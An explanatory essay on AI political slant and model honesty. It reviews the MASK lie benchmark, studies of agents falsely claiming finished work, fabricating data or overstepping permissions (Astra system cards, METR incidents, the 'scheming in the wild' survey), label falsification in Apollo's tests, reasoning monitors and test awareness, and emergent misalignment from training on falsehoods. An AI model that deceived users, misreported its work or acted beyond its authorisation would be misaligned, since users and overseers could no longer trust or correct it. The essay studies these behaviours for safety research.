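Issues & Insights quotes the scholar Thilo Hagendorff, who argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, because the left is more closely associated with those ideals. Gemini's results are evidence that such a model doesn't have to lean left, since Google presumably also wants its model to be honest and harmless, and Gemini rarely took a side.

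If a company knows about an accidental slant and leaves it in place, it has made a choice and bears some responsibility for the slant. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible, and the 2025 study showed that a simple instruction reduces the slant.

ChatGPT neglected the opposition party Tisza in Hungary's 2026 election. Nobody appears to have arranged this, which suggests that an accidental slant can be about as lopsided as a deliberate one. If the cause was the party's rapid rise, ChatGPT should also neglect new parties elsewhere, whatever their politics. If it neglected only parties that one government or company disliked, there would be more reason to suspect a deliberate slant.

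### Which cases were deliberate?

In the table below, "proven" means that the owner announced a change or the company confirmed that someone had made it.

| Case | Intent | Slant or false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump | Proven for one employee; xAI denied that Musk was involved | Slant |
| "White genocide" answers | Proven for whoever changed the prompt | False statements |
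| Grok's move to the right from July 2025 | Proven | Slant |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | Side effect of new instructions, by xAI's account | Both |
| Searches for Musk's opinions | Plausible | Slant |
| Flattery of Musk | Plausible | False statements, many of them absurd |
| Grokipedia | Proven for the political direction, not for particular errors | Both |
| Grok's answer on trans rights in 2026 | Plausible | Slant |
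| Left-leaning answers from other chatbots | Probably a side effect | Slant |
| Wrong answers in the Just Facts test | Probably a side effect | False statements |
| ChatGPT's neglect of Tisza | Probably a side effect | Slant |

Apart from Grokipedia, every proven case involved Grok's system prompt. That doesn't show that only xAI has deliberately slanted a model. Slanting a model through its instructions is among the easiest methods to detect, and users could read Grok's instructions. A company that slanted its model through its choice of training text or its guidelines for raters would leave no instruction for users to find. Grok's record may therefore look worse than its rivals' partly because xAI disclosed more.

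## Do deployed models lie when nobody has asked them to?

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that for several months Grok told a user it was forwarding their suggested edits for Grokipedia to human staff. It gave ticket numbers, promised answers within 48 to 72 hours and described how the staff would publish the changes. None of this was real, and Grok admitted it when confronted. Unlike the changes to Grok's system prompt, these false claims brought Musk and xAI no obvious benefit, and there is no sign that anyone had told Grok to make them.

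The claims were false, but they may not have been lies. Grok may have believed that it couldn't forward anything and said that it could, or it may have guessed wrong about how a reference site handles edits. To find out which, a tester has to ask again under other conditions, as with the false answer about the port city. Here, that means asking both with and without a reason for the model to say something false.

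### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this idea. It has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that people can check, such as whether the American poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. For each example, the test goes through three steps:

1. The model answers a neutral question about the fact three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, it also answers two related questions. If the answers conflict or the model doesn't know, the test records that it has no belief.
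2. The model receives a prompt that makes a false answer convenient. The instructions might cast it as a spokesman for an organisation that the true figure would embarrass.
3. Another model reduces each answer to a plain value, such as "above 5 per cent", and a program compares the values. The model has lied if its answer under pressure clearly contradicts its belief.

The third step doesn't use the true poverty rate. A model that gives the same wrong rate both times counts as honest, and the test measures its accuracy separately. The test doesn't count evasive answers or omissions as lies, so it would miss most slant.

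| Model | Lied when asked once | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Clearly honest when asked once | Accuracy of its beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 44.9% | 21.6% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% | 64.0% | 20.7% | 79.4% |
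| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 67.4% | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 14.2% | 72.5% |

In the remaining cases the model was evasive or had no belief. None of the roughly 30 models the researchers tested was clearly honest even half the time. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The percentages don't show how often the models lie in ordinary use. The researchers dropped or rewrote any prompts that had failed to draw a dishonest answer, so the test is full of situations in which models are likely to lie. The automatic verdicts also have some error, matching the researchers' own labels in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150.

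A separate check supports the test's verdicts. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, the researchers asked it, outside any role the prompt had assigned, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases.

Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more, partly because a small model often has no belief to contradict. When the researchers counted only the facts on which a model had a stable belief, the link between computing power and lying became weaker, and it disappeared when they gave each prompt ten times. So greater capability didn't make these models more honest, but it may not have made them less honest either.

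MASK only partly answers whether models lie unasked. The researchers excluded prompts that openly told the model to lie, but in many of the rest an operator or user plainly wants the false statement, and one of the six types of prompt asks for disinformation. The results matter a great deal for the fear of a dishonest owner, because they indicate that an owner may not need to retrain a model to make it contradict what it believes. Evidence that models lie unasked has to come from cases where neither the owner nor the user wanted a lie.

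### False reports of finished work

Such cases are common enough in programming that developers now test for them. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. When it finishes, it tells the user what it did, and the user often reads only that message.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests on the model it released that September, includes two tests of these final messages. The first uses coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to draw dishonest answers. It counts messages in which the model falsely claims that it completed an action, checked something, had access to a tool or was still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such claims about four times as often as Astra. In the second test, the model needs to search for something,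 but the search tool is broken. Sol failed to admit this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions its products use to discourage such claims, so its customers should see fewer of them.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how the models behave in real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models write a new one, while another AI model simulated the tools' replies. A monitoring program then checked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour and rated their severity from 0 to 4.

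Astra received a flag at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62 per cent of the tasks, and Sol on 19.46 per cent. Most misbehaviour at the lower levels consists of a model overstating its confidence or claiming more success than it had. At severity 3, which covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, Astra received 34 flags (0.063 per cent of the tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135 per cent). Many flags concern other things, such as using a password without permission, so neither figure is a rate of lying. But OpenAI lists deception and concealed uncertainty among the categories that became less common.

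Part of this improvement may not be real, because the monitor judges a model largely by the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning includes less information that could incriminate it than earlier models' reasoning does. A model that misled users just as often but wrote less about it beforehand might also receive fewer flags. Astra also wrote more often than Sol that it might be in a test, in 9.6 per cent of the tasks against 2.8 per cent. That probably doesn't explain the drop in severe flags, which was about as large when OpenAI left those tasks out.

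Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, lost some of Astra's gains. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the model. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

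The public details come from Jain's interview with The Wall Street Journal. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which The Wall Street Journal did not identify. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much more deceptive it was, or whether deception or overreach mattered more in the decision. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company plans to keep the same base model for future versions and reward the right behaviour in training.

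Models from companies other than OpenAI also misreport their work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from safety documents that Anthropic published about its Claude models. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It found some deception as well as overreach in 25 cases, and in five the agent had taken steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so anyone who checked the logs could have caught all of them. METR cautions that companies may have missed worse incidents or kept them private.

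### What users posted on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, collected the case of Grok's imaginary staff and hundreds of others. They searched X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. The search returned about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model picked out 183,420 that might describe a real case, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the strength of their evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

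They call these incidents "scheming-related". They define scheming as covertly pursuing a goal that the user or developer doesn't share, but an incident needs only the unwanted goal or the concealment to count. The total therefore includes agents that disobeyed openly. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent offered some code to a software project, and when a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, which was hostile but not concealed. Most of the incidents are also minor or uncertain. The lowest passing score went to 516 of the 698, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour small or the source somewhat doubtful.

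Many of the examples do involve false statements, however. One agent invented results for a trading strategy test it had never run. Another, CofounderGPT, kept saying it had fixed a fault in a user's dashboard, then made up data so that the dashboard looked right. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user it had saved some files and confirmed this twice when asked to check, but the files existed only in the text of the conversation and later disappeared.

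Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Common Dreams, a news site, reported this as chatbots scheming nearly five times as often. The data don't show how often chatbots scheme, because nobody knows how many conversations there were in which a model could have lied but didn't.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that people were just talking more about AI. Posts with a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of 1.3, and posts that passed the first filter by 1.7, so more talk can't account for the whole increase. But neither comparison measures how many people had started giving work to agents. In those five months, companies released several models built for such work, and the free agent software OpenClaw appeared. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, incidents could have risen this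 much without any change in how the models behave. People may also have posted more screenshots of lying agents because they learned that these attract attention.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Programmers often can't publish conversations from their jobs, and users don't post about falsehoods they haven't noticed, as with the Grok user, who took months to notice. X also has many users who work in technology, which may be why so many of the examples concern code.

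The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi complained that the study relies more on its language than on its data. The word "scheming" does suggest more planning than most of the posts show, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions might explain the most damaging incidents, such as deleted databases. If the screenshots are real, the study establishes that some models make elaborate false claims to ordinary users outside any experiment, but it can't establish how often this happens or whether it is getting worse.

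### Why training could produce these claims

According to Chen and colleagues' survey *AI Deception*, deception requires three conditions at once: training has given the model an incentive to deceive, the model is able to do so, and the situation triggers the deception, for example because nobody is watching closely. The incentives seem to come mainly from rewards and instructions.

The most likely cause of false reports about work is training that rewards models for appearing to succeed. Suppose a model in training has to repair a program and then describe what it did. If whoever assigns the reward relies on the description, "I fixed the fault and all the tests pass" earns the same reward whether or not it is true. A model that writes this after failing will sometimes get a reward that an honest model would miss, and each such reward makes the model a little more likely to write it again.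 The training has then rewarded some lies, although nobody asked for them. Developers can check the program itself, but they can't check everything, and this habit could form where they don't check.

OpenAI's findings fit this account. The company attributes misbehaviour in programming mostly to models that are too eager to complete the task and interpret their permissions too broadly. It also regards deceiving the user as a plausible sign that a model puts finishing the task ahead of everything else. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is done. Training against laziness could plausibly have encouraged false claims of success too, since a finished task and a false claim both end with a message that the work is complete. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and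 Jain described the difficulty as balancing persistence against staying within permission.

Rewarding a model for pleasing the user would produce slightly different lies, ones that calm or flatter. When CofounderGPT's user confronted it over the invented data, it replied that it had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry". That reply fits the theory, but it may not be the real explanation, since an apology may itself be what the user wanted to hear. Grok's confession is open to the same doubt, because chatbots often admit to lying when accused, whether or not they lied.

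The effect of instructions is easier to test, because researchers can add or remove them. Ren and colleagues found that telling Llama 2 7B to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2 per cent, but it still lied in some cases. Instructions can also cause a lie that looks spontaneous. In one of the incidents from X, Gemini mentioned software that a user had worked with before. When the user asked how it knew, it said it had only inferred this. Its written reasoning shows that it had used stored information about the user and had concluded that it must not reveal this. One person who posted about the exchange took it as evidence of a hidden instruction to conceal the source. If there was such an instruction, Google was partly responsible for the lie, even if nobody there had foreseen it.

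### Role-play and guesswork

The word "lie" may be wrong for some of these cases. A language model can continue almost any kind of text in almost any role. An actor who says he is the king of Denmark isn't lying, and neither is someone who guesses wrong. If models are acting or guessing when they make false claims, there is less evidence of deception.

| Case | Innocent explanation | How well it fits |
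|---|---|---|
| Grok's review staff for Grokipedia | A guess, since many websites do have such staff | Fairly well. After the first invention, Grok may simply have kept its story consistent |
| Claude Opus 4.6's unsaved files | It confused a planned step with a completed one | Fairly well for the first claim, less well for the two false confirmations |
| The trading test that never took place | A guess at the likely results | Badly. The agent presented exact dates and profits as measurements |
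| Kimi, a Chinese model, posing as Claude Opus for seven hours | Role-play, since the user had asked for Opus | Partly. The user wanted the real Opus, not an imitation |
| Gemini's denial that it had used stored information | Obedience to an instruction | Well as a cause, but its reasoning named the true source before its answer denied it |
| Gemini's sneers at a rival AI in its written reasoning | The user had apparently asked for a mocking tone | Well |

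The self-reports in MASK can't rule out that the models were role-playing, because an actor will also admit after the play that his lines were untrue. But a theatre audience knows it is watching a play, while a customer who questions a company's chatbot expects true answers. Role-play may explain why a model made a false statement, but the customer is still deceived. Role-play matters more for the fear of AI autonomy, because a model that drops the falsehood as soon as someone ends the role is not protecting a secret aim.

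The better defence, especially for Grok, is that the model was guessing. The study doesn't report a test of this, but someone could have run one by opening a new conversation and asking Grok several times, in neutral words, whether it can pass messages to xAI staff. Its promises to the user would have been lies if it had consistently answered no, and errors if it had invented a new department each time.

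A more general check is whether a model's errors go both ways, since a model that only guessed about its own work should sometimes report failure after it has succeeded. The examples from X are all false reports of success, but people seldom post about work that turned out better than the model said.

A test by Apollo Research, a company that examines AI models for deception, offers cleaner evidence. Apollo gave models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems and checked the data they produced for false labels. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When questioned afterward, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the systems' welfare. Astra produced no false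 labels in those runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. A warning might make careless mistakes rarer but would be unlikely to eliminate them, so Astra's false labels probably depended on the consequences it expected.

That does not amount to a settled plan to deceive. Apollo had three days to run all its tests. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of the tests that someone might be evaluating it. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence of how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

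### What the lies are about

Nearly all of these false claims concern the model itself. Models misreport whether they finished a task, ran a test or saved a file, where they got a piece of information, or who gave permission. In one case, Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website and then claimed that the user had sent it. Even Grok's deception about Grokipedia, a site with a clear political slant, concerned how edits were handled and not the content of any article.

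None of the examples that Shaffer Shane and colleagues publish to illustrate deception is about a political or historical fact, but their method would have hidden most such cases. Their scoring instructions list a "political bias complaint" as noise, to be given 1 point out of 9, so a post about a chatbot that denied a massacre could easily have been excluded. OpenAI's tests cover programming and office work, and MASK avoids disputed subjects. A search specifically for unprompted political lies might find more.

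Users can also more easily notice when a model lies about its work than when it lies about events. Someone who opens a folder and finds it empty knows at once that the model misled them, and can post a screenshot within the hour. The student who asks who fired first in the port city has no similarly direct way to check the answer.

Even so, there is good reason to expect political lies to be rarer when no one has asked for them. Almost any kind of training can reward a model for falsely claiming to have finished a task, but training usually rewards a false claim about an election only if a rater, an owner or the user prefers it. In the censored Chinese models, that preference comes from the law. In a model without such rules, it most likely comes from the user's own opinions.

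## Does teaching a model to lie about politics make it dishonest in general?

Elon Musk and David Sacks both think that teaching a model to lie about politics makes it dishonest in general. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Musk said that making an AI politically correct, so that it says things it doesn't believe, could make it "go insane and do terrible things". Sacks said in May 2026 that an AI taught to lie "can lie to us about what it's doing". If they are right, an owner who makes a chatbot lie about history also makes it harder to control, so political deception is one cause of loss of control.

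Their argument has five steps:

1. An owner trains a model to state political falsehoods.
2. The model learned the truth in pre-training, so it is now saying things that it holds to be false.
3. It learns from this to deceive in general, and not only to give certain answers on certain subjects.
4. It therefore gives people false reports about its own actions too.
5. People can't correct what they don't know about, so they lose control of it.

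The censored Chinese models show that the first two steps can happen, and the fifth is the problem of overseers who receive false reports. The third and fourth steps are uncertain, and only experiments can settle them. Many people lie about one subject and are truthful about the rest, as when a diplomat who repeats his government's line still files accurate expenses.

Musk's example is HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead. HAL killed because its orders conflicted, not because it had picked up a habit of lying. A chatbot that denies a massacre usually has no such conflict, because it can deny the massacre and still help with someone's homework. An agent might have one if its owner told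 it to compile an accurate archive and also to leave the massacre out.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists also discovered new physics, so an AI could be truthful about science without having good values. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. That reply weakens his own case, because a physicist who recites a party line he doesn't believe but is honest in his research lies about only one subject. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a commentary on the interview, calls Musk's ideas about alignment "confused at best". His claim about lying is still worth examining because researchers have found something similar.

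### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code and weren't told about the flaws.

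The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). About 20 per cent of the model's answers on unrelated tasks were misaligned, up from none before the training (*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, 2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

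Betley's team also trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in their tests. They suggested that the teaching examples are consistent with an assistant that means no harm, whereas insecure code that nobody asked for implies malice.

Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car repair. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. This matters for politics because effective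 political falsehoods are usually plausible.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Pre-training exposes a model to text by and about every sort of person, including swindlers and villains. To predict this text well, the model has to learn what such characters tend to say. Further training on bad advice makes the model give bad advice more often. It can do this by strengthening a character who gives bad advice, and that character might also recommend crimes such as robbing a bank.

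Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into about two million features, then looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. The feature with the most influence over misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly and saw the behaviour change.

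Whether political lies have this effect probably depends on which character fits them best. It may be a press officer, who gives the ministry's version of a shooting but can be reliable about whether he has saved a file. If it is a cynic who says whatever suits him, the training would be more likely to affect the model's reports about its own work.

### Training on answers the model disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, came closer to the political case by training models on harmless false statements. They collected wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong answer was that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and a very wrong one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked these models unrelated questions.

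The more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned its trained copy became. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent at the lowest level of disbelief to over 60 per cent at the highest. The trained copies gave wrong answers in free text but still assigned the right answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this inconsistency between a model's output and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

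They then trained models on one false fact at a time, using 12 facts that the original model clearly knew. One of the falsehoods was that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, and another was that Germany's parliament rejected the 2024 law legalising cannabis. The researchers implanted each in two ways:

- **By instruction.** A model wrote answers under orders to get the subject wrong and never admit it. The researchers deleted the orders and trained on the questions and answers alone.
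- **By immersion.** The orders described a world in which the falsehood was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be the case. The researchers deleted these orders too.

Training by instruction caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained that way, those that still represented the true fact most strongly were the most misaligned.

These results support Musk's view that making a model say what it doesn't believe is dangerous. But they also suggest that an owner who convinces the model that the falsehood is true may get the propaganda with less misalignment. Slocum and colleagues' invented documents might do this, although Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test them. If a government doctored the whole archive before pre-training, its model might have no conflict between what it believes and what it says.

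The model's belief may not be the only cause of these results, because the two methods also produced differently worded answers, which a simple program that counted words could usually tell apart. Results on harmful requests were mixed, since the model that denied Brexit complied slightly more often than its truthful counterpart, while the model that denied the cannabis law complied less often. The main tests measured misalignment on general questions, so they don't show whether the models would lie about their own work.

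Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty more directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers and then ran parts of MASK, the test that compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. On one set of questions, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On another set, about disinformation, the score was higher after incorrect mathematics than after correct mathematics.

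They also reported that mixing 1 per cent of bad medical advice into ordinary training data reduced honesty by 25 per cent in a small Qwen model and by 8 per cent in Llama. On a separate test of deception, Llama deceived less often when 5 per cent of the data was bad than when none was, so small amounts of bad data don't have a consistent effect.

Training a model to lie about politics may also cause much less dishonesty than ordinary training does. Patel told Musk that rewarding models for falsely claiming success is a more general problem than politics. Preliminary tests by Wang and colleagues support him. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived more and were more likely to undermine oversight.

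### How solid is the effect?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research of this kind needs stronger evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual text and still found misalignment in 5.9 per cent of coherent answers after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on toilet humour. When they scored the same set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

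Small rates are therefore weak evidence about lying in particular, although this can't explain a rise to over 60 per cent. Gupta and colleagues also raise the problem of role-play in MASK. Hu and colleagues' models may have become more willing to play a role rather than less honest.

It is unclear whether the effect survives in real products, where developers mix bad examples with a great deal of good training. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from the insecure-code model with fewer than 200 examples of good code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide misalignment without removing it. When they trained GPT-4o on a mixture that contained 20 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code, the figure was 22.3 per cent.

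They also tested whether developers can prevent the spread by framing the training differently. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a standing instruction that the model answers trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. The idea is that a model given a reason for its wrong answers should be less likely to learn a bad character from them. This mostly worked. The trained model showed no misalignment under a similar harmless instruction, but under the exact training instruction, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) partially replicated the experiment with a Qwen model and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 under the harmless instruction.

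Innocent-sounding instructions can also bring the misalignment back. GPT-4.1 models that had been trained on insecure code under an instruction calling them evil became misaligned when told they were "a maximally truth-seeking AI". An instruction to tell it like it is and not worry about offending the politically correct had an especially large effect. Neither instruction affected the original GPT-4.1, so the effect depended on the training. An owner who has taught a model to lie can't make it honest just by telling it to seek the truth.

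A model trained to lie about politics might therefore pass a general honesty test and still mislead people when a conversation gets close to politics.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

If training a model to lie about politics made it dishonest in general, censored Chinese models should do badly on honesty tests unrelated to politics. DeepSeek-V3 scored between GPT-4o and Grok 2 on MASK, one such honesty test, but these models differ in too many other ways for the ranking to isolate the effect of censorship. Casademunt and colleagues found that training censored models to be honest in general made them more truthful about politics, but that doesn't show that training a model to lie about politics makes it less honest about other things.

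A study by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike is more suggestive. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes giving DeepSeek-R1 the same 50 programming tasks with different standing instructions. Some instructions said who or what the code was for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike used 121 combinations of such details, repeated each task five times, and had an AI model rate the security of the code. Its ratings matched a human's in 91 per cent of a sample of 85.

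Without such details, 19 per cent of R1's code was vulnerable. For the control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. In one case, R1 wrote badly flawed payment software for a financial institution in Tibet and insisted that it followed "PayPal's best practices". This is the kind of false report about its own work that worries Sacks, but it's a single example and may have been an honest mistake.

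Several explanations are possible:

- **Deliberate sabotage.** DeepSeek could have trained R1 to write bad code for the government's enemies. CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely.
- **Emergent misalignment.** This is the explanation CrowdStrike finds plausible. Training in the party's views may have taught R1 to associate these groups with bad things, and the association then affected its code.
- **Less reasoning.** R1 often skips its written reasoning on censored subjects, as Naseh and colleagues found, and CrowdStrike reports that models which reason tend to write safer code. A political term could therefore make the code worse without any bad intent. Comparing the length of the reasoning would help to check this.
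- **Chance.** The figure for the control system in Tibet rests on 250 answers, so it represents 68 vulnerable ones against about 48 expected. Among 121 combinations, one or two gaps of that size could arise by luck. The similar results for several sensitive groups make this less likely to be the whole story.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a website for Uyghurs, and every version had severe flaws. A football fan club's website had milder ones, which counts against the idea that R1 is just careless with small community projects. But even if CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is right, the damage appeared only when a political term was present. It would therefore be a conditional effect like the ones Dubiński and colleagues produced, and wouldn't show that R1 is less honest with everybody.

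### Whose lies count?

People who make this argument often call something a lie when others would call it a contested judgement. Musk treats political correctness as a case of an AI saying what it doesn't believe. But when ChatGPT argues against the death penalty, it may not be denying any fact, and tests of slant don't show that it holds a contrary view. *Knowingly Wrong* gives no reason to expect harm from an opinion that the model would express in every setting. The Chinese models' answers about Tiananmen fit Musk's description much better than most answers that conservatives call woke.

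Whether training teaches a model to lie depends on what the model believes, which may differ from what its owner believes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts what it has learned from a false one. If Musk trained Grok to reject claims it had absorbed from the press, he would run the risk he warns about, even if he were right about the press. Since Grok started out on the left, pushing it to the right probably contradicted more of what it had learned than pushing it further left would have.

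Musk has said that "rigorous adherence to truth" is the only way to build safe AI. In *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasts that statement with Grok's assessment of Musk, which mentions "a casual disregard for vetting". A chatbot's opinion of its owner proves little. Grok's record of altered instructions is better evidence that xAI hasn't followed the principle consistently, but it can't show whether the principle is true, because most of the known changes were to the system prompt and the argument is about what a model learns in training. Grok 2's poor result on MASK came before those changes, so they can't explain it.

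A reader of Marcus's post objected that a language model learns only which words are likely to follow others, and so has no truth to adhere to. *Knowingly Wrong* suggests otherwise for simple facts, because the models still preferred the right answer on multiple-choice questions after learning to write the wrong one. For a disputed judgement about history, it is much less clear what the model's answer would contradict.

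### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test steps 3 and 4 by training copies of one model differently and comparing how honestly the copies report their own work. The political facts should be ones the original model clearly knows.

| Training given to the copy | What it is for |
|---|---|
| True statements about political events | The baseline |
| False statements about the same events, which the model disbelieves | The case Musk and Sacks describe |
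| The same falsehoods, with documents that convince the model of them | Separates lying from being mistaken |
| False answers to trivia that the model knows equally well | Shows whether politics matters |
| Refusals to discuss the events | Tests censorship without falsehoods |
| One-sided answers on questions of value | Tests the complaint about "woke AI" |
| Harmless but strange text | Shows what any unusual training does |

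Each copy would also get the ordinary post-training of a commercial chatbot, since an effect that this training removes would matter much less. The copies would then do office and programming tasks in which something sometimes goes wrong, such as a search tool failing or a folder rejecting a file. A program would compare each final message with the log of what the model did. Nobody would give the model a role or a reason to lie, which avoids the main objection to MASK. Half the tasks would mention the political subject in passing, to detect an effect like the one in DeepSeek's code.

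If Musk and Sacks are right, the copies trained to lie about politics should make more false reports than the baseline copies, even on tasks unrelated to politics. If the convinced copies made as many false reports as the copies trained to lie, the cause would have to be something other than saying what the model disbelieves. If the copies trained on strange text also made as many, lying would not be the cause at all.

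The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the baseline copies made false reports in 5 per cent of tasks, detecting a rise to 7 per cent would take about 2,200 tasks for each kind of training. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because copies trained on the same data can behave differently.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that training a model to lie more often may teach it only a reflex. If the model then showed no general dishonesty, the training might have been too crude to produce real deception. Casademunt and colleagues also note that deception implanted in a laboratory may not resemble what real products do. Researchers could address this by training a model on a real product's censored answers, as Naseh and colleagues did when they passed R1's censorship on to a small Qwen model. They could then compare it with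 a second copy trained on the same number of accurate answers, and a university could probably afford to train both.

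## How much can a conversation with an AI change what someone believes?

Studies of censored and slanted chatbots have mostly examined the answers, not what people believed after reading them. Other researchers have measured the effect on people, usually by paying thousands of them to discuss politics with an AI. Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100.
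2. A computer assigns each participant to a group at random.
3. One group talks to an AI that has instructions to argue for the statement. The control group talks to an AI about something unrelated, or has no conversation.
4. Everyone rates the statement again.

Suppose the AI argues against the statement that the port city should compensate the families of the dead. Average agreement falls from 60 to 49 among people who talked to that AI, and from 60 to 59 in the control group. The effect is 10 points, because agreement would have fallen by one point anyway. Random assignment matters because people who choose to argue with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who don't.

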